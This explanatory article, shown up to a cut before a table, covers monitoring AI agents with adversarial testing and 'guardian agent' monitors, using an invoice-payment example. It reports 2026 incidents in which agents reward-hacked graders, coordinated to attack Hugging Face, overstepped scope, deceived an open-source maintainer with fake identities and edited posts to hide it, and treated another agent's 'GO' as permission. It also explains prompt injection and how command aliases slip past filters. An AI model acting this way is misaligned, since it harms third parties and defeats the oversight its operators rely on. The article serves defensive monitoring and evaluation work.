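# Adversarial testing and guardian agents for monitoring AI agents

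## What AI agents do and why they are watched

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent sends the e-mail, changes the file or pays the bill itself, often with nobody checking the step before it takes effect. Developers and the companies that use agents therefore need other ways to find out when one goes wrong. They rely largely on tests designed to provoke failures and on a second AI system that watches the agent.

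### One invoice from start to finish

A company might use an agent in its accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers. The company gives the agent access to a mailbox, the vendor file (the list of approved suppliers and their bank details) and the payment system, and instructs it to pay valid invoices by their due date. An e-mail arrives from a paper supplier with an invoice for $4,200.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox by itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. Each request to an outside program is called a tool call, and an agent acts on the world through these calls. The model reads each result and writes the next request until the job is done, which takes four calls for the invoice.

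| Step | Tool call | What the transcript gains |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Open the message in the mailbox | The request and the full text of the e-mail |
| Look up the supplier | Search the vendor file | The request and the supplier's entry, with the bank account on file |
| Propose the payment | Create a draft in the payment system | Payee, account, amount and date, sometimes with the model's written reasons |
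| Execute the payment | Release the draft | The request and the payment system's confirmation |

The first two calls fetch information, the third creates a draft that anyone with access can delete, and the fourth moves the money. Anyone who wants to stop a bad payment has to step in before the fourth call runs, because afterwards they can only try to get the money back.

The transcript records the whole run. It typically contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and each tool's output, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Some transcripts also include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

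### What can go wrong

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Monitoring should also cover a few other problems when an agent reads e-mail from strangers and spends its employer's money.

The simplest risk is an honest mistake. An agent might misplace a decimal point, or pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. Such errors are easy to miss when the rest of the work is fluent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to help with an investigation in the summer of 2026. One of them drew a chart that left out a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that its investigators did not notice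 the missing data for some time.

Outsiders can also steer an agent. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in data a model reads, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from the user. The paper supplier's e-mail might include a line in white type telling the agent to use a new bank account and skip the vendor file. This can work because the employer's instructions and the e-mail both reach the model as text. Agents can also attempt prompt injections themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent under test at AISI in July 2026 tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and execute them.

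Users may also misuse an agent deliberately. An employee could ask the accounts-payable agent to add a cousin's firm to the vendor file and pay its first bill. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete files, so it deletes the logs, even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group. In another scenario from the guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad rights to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent made every entry.

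Reward hacking, which requires no ill will from anyone, is when an agent scores well on a task by cheating the grading instead of doing what its developers or users wanted. If the company rated its accounts-payable agent by the number of invoices it closed per day, the agent might close disputed ones without settling them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a real case from METR's tests, in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program to solve a programming-contest problem. The model worked out that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Other models also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

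An agent may also pursue the right goal by unauthorised means. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found this in a cybersecurity test that required Claude Opus 4.7 to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. A misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet, and a real company had a similar name. The model recognised in its reasoning that this company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic at first described this and two related incidents as closer to operational failures. It later called the model's conduct reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearly stating what is off limits helps with at least some models.

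Interactions between agents can also cause harm, even when each agent might have behaved acceptably alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. An OpenAI agent was considering whether to run code on the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but paused after noting in its reasoning that its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board that the agents shared, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the post as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

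### Two incidents in 2026

That exchange comes from the larger of two incidents that changed how developers think about monitoring agents. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, so some may have had no solution.

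On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service they could all reach. METR, which investigated with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model drove most of this, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about a twentieth of the agents involved.

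The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive: OpenAI stresses their search for ready-made solutions, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both describe reward hacking, which was futile in this case. The agents had already found a way to compute the secret strings, but they mistakenly expected OpenAI's scorer to check their transcripts and reject an answer reached by the wrong route.

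OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought down the service they were using. OpenAI removed the access the agents had gained and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the people leading the response had not understood the significance of the message board. The alert that revealed what had happened came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

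These alerts came from security tools that watch networks and accounts. OpenAI also used AI monitors to read its models' chain of thought during many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. It now estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what behaviour to look for. An earlier page also might not have stopped the run, which continued after people looked at the alert of 27 June.

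AISI's own incident came later the same month. Its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. They left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

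In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had instructed the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but the prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

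The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation, and says this could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists adding real-time monitoring as one of three changes completed before most testing resumed.

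Neither incident shows how often an accounts-payable agent would misbehave, because both involved very hard hacking tasks with the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use. But The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. In both incidents described here, organisations with expert security staff learned days late what their own agents were doing.

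### Why people cannot read it all

A person who read the right transcript at the right moment would have seen the trouble in either incident, but finding that transcript is difficult. In one early study, AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation says it did the same when it searched its own tests for cheating, because reviewing every transcript manually was infeasible.

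After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. One person spending a minute on each of those would need about 85 years of full-time work, and the runs involved in the incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Searching fewer transcripts can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 and missed an incident from January 2026, which came to light only in August.

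Speed matters as much as volume. The accounts-payable agent can release a payment seconds after drafting it, so an auditor who reads the transcript the next morning is too late to stop it. The company could have a clerk approve every payment, and probably should for large sums, but checking each invoice properly would mean doing most of the work the agent was meant to save.

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and measure its failures, for instance by sending the accounts-payable agent a forged invoice with planted instructions. A guardian agent is an AI monitor that oversees other agents and may also redirect, block or escalate their actions. It could, for example, hold the $4,200 payment until someone has confirmed the bank account. Using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is already typical, according to AISI's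 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

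## What counts as a guardian agent

The term "guardian agent" comes from Gartner, a technology research and consulting firm. Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents in a June press release as "AI-based technologies designed to support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI". On its own, this definition covers almost any safety product that uses a model, but the release also describes two roles. A guardian agent can be an assistant that helps people review content and keep track of AI systems. It can also act as an independent agent that makes and carries out plans and redirects or blocks the actions of other agents. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines the term more briefly as "AI designed to monitor other AI".

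The press release names three types of guardian, and a company could use all of them on its accounts-payable agent.

| Type | Task, according to Gartner | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Check what AI systems produce "for accuracy and acceptable use" | Compares the agent's draft reply to a supplier with the invoice |
| Monitors | Keep track of what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up | Notices two payments to one supplier in a week and tells a clerk |
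| Protectors | Automatically change or block an agent's actions and permissions while it is working | Holds the $4,200 payment because the bank account is new |

Gartner's other page arranges much the same functions as phases of development. Guardians first check the quality of output, later observe and explain how other AI systems work, and finally detect and shut down rogue AI. The page also stretches the idea to include an example with no other AI to monitor, in which parents use a guardian agent to check that a newly licensed teenage driver has arrived safely.

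Gartner also predicted that guardian agents would account for at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its press release gives neither a method for the forecast nor an estimate of the market's size. The release also includes figures from a May 2025 webinar poll of 147 technology executives, 28% of whom had deployed AI agents. The poll was about agents in general, so it is weak support for a forecast of spending on guardian agents.

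Researchers mostly use terms other than "guardian agent". They use "monitor" for anything that reads an agent's behaviour and returns a verdict on it, whether a model, a set of rules or a person. This is much broader than Gartner's type of the same name. Security papers tend to use "guard" and "guardrail". *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), which covers agents that test computer systems by attacking them, lists several examples. ToolSafe checks each step and gives feedback before a tool call runs, SafeAgent validates the use of tools and plugins, and MindGuard inspects an agent's decision process for signs that someone has poisoned the information attached to a tool. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) uses "agent-based guardrail" for a control outside the model and its prompts.

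"Guardrail" on its own is a looser term. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses it for mechanisms, policies and constraints in general, including limits on access to sensitive data. Gartner's term, "guardian agent", now also appears in research, as in the title of *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents fail when they use tools.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft gave the name Guardian Agents to a new team of AI agents in its security product, Project Perception, on 19 October 2026, the day it published Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). Project Perception already had three teams of agents. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) explains that the red team simulates attacks, the blue team detects threats and the green team fixes problems. The Guardian Agents watch the AI agents that a company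 itself has deployed.

Microsoft compares those agents to insiders, people whose jobs give them access to confidential systems. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) quotes Abdo as cautioning, "This does not mean agents are inherently malicious." The concern is that an agent may reach its goal in an unintended way, or that somebody may take control of it.

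The system first has to find the agents. According to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Microsoft's tools can now recognise 60 types of agent on employees' machines, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The system then gives each agent a risk score and keeps updating it. Microsoft combines identity, data, cloud, endpoint, network and runtime signals, according to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026). An endpoint is a device such as a laptop, and runtime signals come from software while it is running.

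The score rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or employer intended. For the accounts-payable agent, downloading the whole vendor file or contacting an unfamiliar server might raise it. These signals mostly show what an agent does. Lagonsin reports that Microsoft thinks stronger oversight will need more insight into why the agent does it, including access to the reasoning behind a model's decisions. OpenAI's internal monitors already read some of this kind of reasoning.

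As the score rises, the system restricts the agent more. The agent might lose permission to change anything but keep read access. The system can also limit which data and network connections the agent can reach, or end temporary permissions early. Higher-impact actions may have to wait until a person with a verified identity approves them. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops the environment in which the agent runs.

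Dynamic Conditional Access applies these limits. The Guardian Agents investigate when a risk score changes, and can then recommend containment or impose it themselves. People keep control of the policies and approval rules. If Microsoft's product stopped the $4,200 payment, the component responsible might well be an access policy that Microsoft doesn't call a guardian.

Digital Matters, citing *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026), says the features were in private preview at the time, with broader availability planned for Microsoft's Ignite conference in November. It adds that customers need either the Microsoft 365 E7 plan, at $99 per user per month, or a combination of other Microsoft products.

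### Three properties behind the label

The term "guardian agent" combines three properties that a product can have separately. The guardian is a different system from the agent it monitors. It uses a model to make judgments, so it can consider circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for. It can also intervene.

A guardian agent must be separate from the agent it monitors and use a model to judge that agent's behaviour. Its power to intervene can vary more, because Gartner counts systems that only report on the agent as well as systems that block its actions. Older tools typically lack at least one of these three features.

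| Tool | Separate from the agent? | Judges by means of a model? | Can intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Yes | Often | Yes, by blocking text |
| Fixed rule engine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logging tool | Yes | No | No |
| Human approval | Yes | No, a person judges | Yes |
| Agent's self-check | No | Yes | Only if the agent acts on it |
| Guardian agent | Yes | Yes | From raising an alert to stopping the agent |

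A content filter scans text entering or leaving a model for forbidden material. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of masking personal details in a customer record before a model summarises it. Many filters are themselves models, so the three properties do not fully separate them from guardians. The remaining difference is that a filter examines text, while a guardian has to judge an action in context. For example, a request to send $4,200 to a certain account contains no forbidden words, but whether it is a bad payment depends on the invoice, the vendor file and the task the company set. Gartner's reviewers are a borderline case, since some of them would only check text.

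A fixed rule engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing agents, describes rules for a diagnostic agent in healthcare. The agent may read and analyse patient records but cannot alter them or issue prescriptions, and the rules either block sensitive actions or send them to formal oversight. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a related design, the shared-record guardrail, which checks every action against a common record and restricts agents to approved tasks. Such controls are predictable and unaffected by a persuasive e-mail, but they can fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. A guardian may well include some fixed rules, and Gartner's account of guardian agents mentions deterministic evaluations, which always give the same result for the same input.

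Logging tools record what an agent did without judging it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that every meaningful action by a model should leave readable, tamper-proof evidence. He has a product to sell, but the advice is sound for any company that uses agents. However, a good log does not reveal a bad payment by itself. In the Australian guidance's procurement scenario, the log entries looked normal because a trusted agent had made them all.

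With human approval, a person judges the action. A clerk who phones the paper supplier about its new bank account can learn things that aren't in any transcript. The two methods also work well together, because a guardian can let routine payments through and hold the doubtful ones for the clerk. Gartner presents saving human attention in this way as a main purpose of guardian agents.

An agent's self-check uses a model, but the check isn't separate from the agent. The company might instruct its agent to review each payment before releasing it, which would probably catch some mistakes. But whatever misled the agent is usually still in its context during the review. The OpenAI agent that paused during the attack on Hugging Face had checked itself correctly, but still accepted another agent's "GO" as permission.

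Nadella's essay opposes making any model responsible for verifying its own work and places the controls over a model's access and actions outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. Microsoft's design also applies this principle to monitoring. An agent can run inside a sealed environment while the monitoring stays outside, and Riley writes that a compromised agent cannot switch it off there.

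### Hard cases

The company could run two copies of the same model, one instructed to pay invoices and the other to look for bad payments. The second copy is a guardian if the two operate separately, meaning that ordinary software sends it each proposed payment and enforces its verdict, and the first copy can neither skip the check nor edit the answer. If the paying agent decides when to ask for a review and may ignore the result, the arrangement is a self-check.

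Nadella's essay goes further and recommends model diversity, so that no important outcome depends on a single model. This is good advice, because two copies of a model probably share weaknesses. But a guardian that uses the same model as the agent it monitors still counts as a guardian, though it may be a poor one.

A rule engine that refuses any payment to an account missing from the vendor file also fails the definition, because it does not use a model to judge the agent's actions. It is separate from the agent and has the power to block payments. It would stop the payment requested in the hidden white text, probably more dependably than a guardian would. But it would not block a payment to a supplier with a valid account that had billed an office of six people for 400 boxes of paper.

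The name of a product or paper doesn't determine whether a system is a guardian agent either. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* intercept each proposed tool call and receive the agent's plan and the details of the request. They then pass the call, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, they block the call permanently and alert a person, who gets the full history. *GuardianAgentBench* describes these guardrails as rule-based, and a set of fixed rules would not count as a guardian on its own, even if it behaved as one would expect a guardian to. It could be part of a guardian if it passed unclear cases to a model for judgement.

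There may be good reasons to prefer rules to a guardian agent. Nadella wants strong deterministic systems around models. The essay recommends using models to test and verify one another, but warns that one opaque model watching another can amount to "nested black boxes". A company that only needs to restrict payments to vendors in its vendor file could reasonably decide it does not need a guardian for that.

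A model that reads the logs the next day meets Gartner's description of a monitor, provided it does so regularly and somebody follows up its findings. It reads about a payment too late to stop it, though its verdict might still suspend the agent's access to the payment system and so protect later payments. This matters to buyers because two products can both be labelled guardians when only one of them can hold a payment. A one-off search of old transcripts, such as the one Anthropic ran after its own incidents, is better called an audit because it does not provide ongoing oversight of an agent in use.

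The last difficult case is a guardian that rewrites the agent's plan. Gartner's definition allows this, since guardians may make plans themselves and redirect the actions of others. But sending a plan back is quite different from replacing it. With ToolSafe or *GuardianAgentBench*, the agent receives feedback and can try again, and the new attempt is also checked. A guardian takes over the agent's job if it changes the payee on a draft payment and releases the money.

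A guardian that rewrites a payment is still a guardian in relation to the original agent, but nobody is overseeing the payment it has written. Nadella argues that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it, and a guardian that approves its own corrections comes close to doing so. A company could avoid this by limiting the guardian to suggestions, or by sending every rewritten draft to a clerk before the payment system releases it.

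## How a guardian agent checks and stops actions

A guardian can stop a payment only if it runs between the agent and the payment system. Designs differ mainly in what information the guardian has about the action and how long it takes to judge it.

### One check on the $4,200 invoice

The accounts-payable agent has drafted the payment and writes the tool call that would release the $4,200. The software that normally carries out the agent's calls instead pauses the agent and sends this call to the guardian before the payment system receives anything.

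The call contains a payee, an account number, an amount and a date, but these don't show whether the company owes the money. The software therefore adds context, such as the company's instructions, the transcript so far and the supplier's entry in the vendor file. Some guardians can also look things up. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run read-only checks when it lacks information, though according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* it rarely does.

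The guardian then applies a policy, which sets out what the agent may and may not do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did and why, lists what such a check can cover: whether the agent has permission to use the tool, whether the user wants the action, whether the details are in the right format, and whether sensitive details come from a trusted source. The first three are easy to check here, because the company gave the agent access to the payment system, told it to pay valid invoices, and would get an error from a malformed draft anyway. The fourth is harder, because it depends on where the account number came from. If it came from the vendor file, the payment is probably fine, but if it came from the e-mail, the guardian has good reason to stop the payment.

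The guardian returns a verdict, usually with a reason, and ordinary software enforces it.

| Verdict | What happens to the $4,200 |
|---|---|
| Allow | The payment system releases the draft |
| Change | The software puts the account on file into the draft and sends the new draft for another check |
| Hold | The draft waits until a clerk has phoned the supplier |
| Block | The call never runs, and the agent receives a refusal |

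When a guardian refuses an action, it has to tell the agent what to do next, or the agent may look for another way to send the money. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and instructs it not to work around the refusal to get the same result. The agent may continue only with a much safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. The accounts-payable agent could pay the account on file instead, or ask the clerk which account is right.

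The guardian may also fail to answer. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source guardian of the same name that requests a review whenever its language model is unreachable or its own code crashes. Holding a payment is the better default, since making a supplier wait a day usually does less harm than paying a thief.

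### Setting the threshold

Many guardians calculate a score before they give a verdict. If the score s runs from 0 (surely fine) to 1 (surely bad), the company picks a threshold t and the guardian applies a simple rule:

block if s ≥ t

Suppose the guardian scores a routine paper order at 0.05, an invoice from a supplier that has changed banks at 0.40, and a payment that follows hidden instructions in an e-mail at 0.85. With the threshold t at 0.5, it blocks only the fraudulent payment. Lowering t to 0.3 also blocks the honest supplier's invoice, and raising it to 0.9 lets the fraud through. Changing the threshold can only reduce misses at the risk of more false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, the company has to improve the scores, for instance by giving the guardian the vendor file.

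A company can also use two thresholds, so that the guardian holds payments with middling scores for a clerk to check and blocks only those with the highest scores. Holding a payment is worthwhile when sL ≥ c, where s is the probability that the payment is bad, L is the loss if it is bad and c is the cost of the clerk's time to check it. The lower threshold is therefore t = c/L. If a check costs $21, the guardian should hold the $4,200 payment if the chance that it is bad is at least 0.5%. For a $42 payment, the threshold would be 50%.

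This calculation assumes that the clerk always finds the problem and that the score is a real probability. A language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 might give 0.3 to payments that turn out to be bad only one time in a hundred. Before relying on the scores, the company would have to compare them with the outcomes of past payments.

### Rules written in advance

Two earlier systems, AgentSpec and GuardAgent, rely mostly on rules to judge actions. According to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), AgentSpec provides a language in which developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For the invoice, the trigger would be any call that releases a payment, the condition an account missing from the vendor file, and the enforcement step holding the draft.

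GuardAgent uses a model to turn a safety request into code that tests another agent's actions, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check. A finance manager could ask for a ban on payments to unlisted accounts without knowing how to program. Somebody can read the code before the company uses it, and the code will treat identical payments the same way. But if the model misunderstood the request, the code will repeat the mistake on every payment. A related system, ShieldAgent, extracts rules from policy documents.

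Rules of this sort usually check the pending call and perhaps a marker set earlier in the session. That isn't enough to catch a duplicate payment, because the payee, account and amount are all correct and only the record of the first payment shows the error. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail for such cases. Its verdict can depend on the current state of the records, earlier actions, what the user has seen, any prior authorisation and whether the agent has already tried the same operation. It uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and comes with a proof that it admits a call only if the policy allows it. The proof doesn't show that the policy is complete, so the guardrail could still admit a duplicate payment if the company forgot to write a rule against it.

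### Single actions and whole runs

A guardian that judges one call at a time is simpler and needs less data than one that keeps the history of the run, but it can miss an attack that the history would reveal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two recorded banking runs that can't be told apart by the final call alone. In both, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an e-mail with planted instructions.

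Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection. They compared a rule that flagged every transfer with one that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data. The second rule flagged fewer harmless runs (24% instead of 44%) but also caught fewer successful attacks (70% instead of 79.2%). There were only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, checking the payee's history also removed 75 false alarms and added none. The recordings can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

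A rule that checks actions against an agent's history is useful only if an attacker can't write to that history. When the researchers added one line that made the attacker look like a known payee, the rule cleared 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The revised rule would still trust an altered vendor file.

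In the same study, a broader set of rules, triggered mostly by the type of action, gave a warning before the harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks. In another 17.7%, the only warning came at the harmful call itself. A guardian that intercepts each call could still stop those attacks, but one that reads the transcript every few minutes probably could not.

A model can also use the history. StepGuard, a model trained to check each action before it runs, learned from pairs of safe and unsafe runs that share the same context but differ in the action taken at the risky step. This should teach it to judge the action itself, not just whether the context looks alarming. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *StepGuard* that the model reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 percentage points.

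AgentTrust keeps a history too, and compares it with seven patterns of attack. In one, an agent reads a file of secrets, encodes it and sends it to an outside address, though each step could be innocent alone. The value of this feature remains unknown. Yang found that switching it off made no difference to accuracy, but the tests presented every action separately, so there were no sequences to detect.

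### What a command says and what it does

Shell commands are especially hard to judge because the text may not reveal the effect. An agent, or an attacker steering it, can give the delete command another name and run it under that name, so a filter looking for the usual wording misses it. AgentTrust rewrites each command in nine ways to undo common disguises. It checks every version against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and the most severe result determines the verdict. It can also suggest a safer command, such as one that gives fewer people permission to change a folder.

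Without the rewriting, AgentTrust's miss rate on 630 test scenarios rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Both figures are probably lower than a company would see in practice, because Yang added rules after finding scenarios that AgentTrust had missed and kept those scenarios in the test.

Even with the disguises removed, AgentTrust still evaluates only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that cleans up and rebuilds a software project. A file inside each project defines what "clean" means, so the same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. No guardian could distinguish the two cases by reading the command alone.

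The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, a sandbox (a sealed environment) without network access, and runs the command there. It records which files the command changed, which connections it attempted and whether it read any passwords, then gives a language model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

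The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper, which gives the guardian model a report of the command's real effects, reduced this to 7.8% and blocked 1% of the harmless twins. The same model without the report allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins. Asking a model to predict the effects from the code reduced harm to 3.9% but still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

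Another system in the comparison showed the agent a summary of its changes and let it decide whether to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of all the tasks ended in harm. This is good evidence that something other than the agent should make the decision, before the changes become permanent.

Caper can't rehearse the release of a payment, because restoring a snapshot doesn't bring back money that has left the bank. But the accounts-payable agent creates a draft first, which serves some of the same purpose. The guardian should read the draft from the payment system rather than rely on the agent's description of it. With software, a malicious program might detect the sandbox and behave well until it is outside. Wu and colleagues did not test against such programs.

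### Predicting where a run is heading

Some runs become dangerous even though no single step breaks a rule. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The paper's monitor, ProbGuard, estimates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it is too low.

ProbGuard uses a Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving from one to another. The next state depends only on the current one. Experts choose a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved between states in recorded runs.

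A chain for the invoice agent could have three states: a draft whose account number nobody has verified, a correct payment, and a payment to the wrong account. The last two are end states. Suppose the records contain 100 steps that began with an unverified draft.

| Next state | Times observed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Draft still unverified | 60 | 0.6 |
| Correct payment | 30 | 0.3 |
| Money in the wrong account | 10 | 0.1 |

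Let p be the probability that a run with an unverified draft ends safely. It can end safely at the next step, with probability 0.3, or remain unverified, with probability 0.6, and face the same odds again:

p = 0.3 + 0.6p

This gives p = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The next step has a 10% chance of sending the money to the wrong account, but the whole run has a 25% chance, so a guardian that looked only one step ahead would underestimate the danger.

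ProbGuard intervenes when p is below a threshold θ. In this run, it would intervene with θ at 0.9 but not at 0.7. Because p measures safety, raising θ makes the monitor stricter, unlike raising t in the earlier rule, which makes a guardian more lenient. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every possible move so that it doesn't treat moves missing from the records as impossible. In the example, this lowers p slightly, to 31/42, or about 0.74.

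The monitor can halt the run, or it can re-prompt the agent by adding a warning to its instructions and letting it choose again. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. Wang and Wei compared the two responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded runs for each task.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
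|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline's task completion. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept only about 18% of the baseline's task completion. Re-prompting also did better on both measures than halting with θ at 0.5. Re-prompting seems the better choice when a mistake is tolerable, but it depends on the agent heeding the warning. For a large payment, a company would want software that enforces the verdict.

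These results come from a small, older model in a simulated home, so the percentages may not carry over to an agent that pays invoices. The thresholds don't carry over reliably even between the paper's own experiments. One experiment tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, whose software did not use a language model. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the false-positive rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

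The Markov chain's predictions also depend only on the current state, so a draft that has stayed unverified for 20 steps gets the same chance of a safe ending as a new one. Developers can add facts to the states, but each new true-or-false fact can double the number of states, and every state needs enough recorded runs. The method can offer a formal guarantee, but that would have required at least 530 runs per task instead of the 30 used.

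### Cost, delay and the order of checks

The methods described so far differ greatly in speed. The fixed-policy check in the table below is the Open Agent Passport, a specification that *Sovereign Agentic Loops* describes. The check intercepts each tool call, compares it with written policies and keeps a signed record of the decision.

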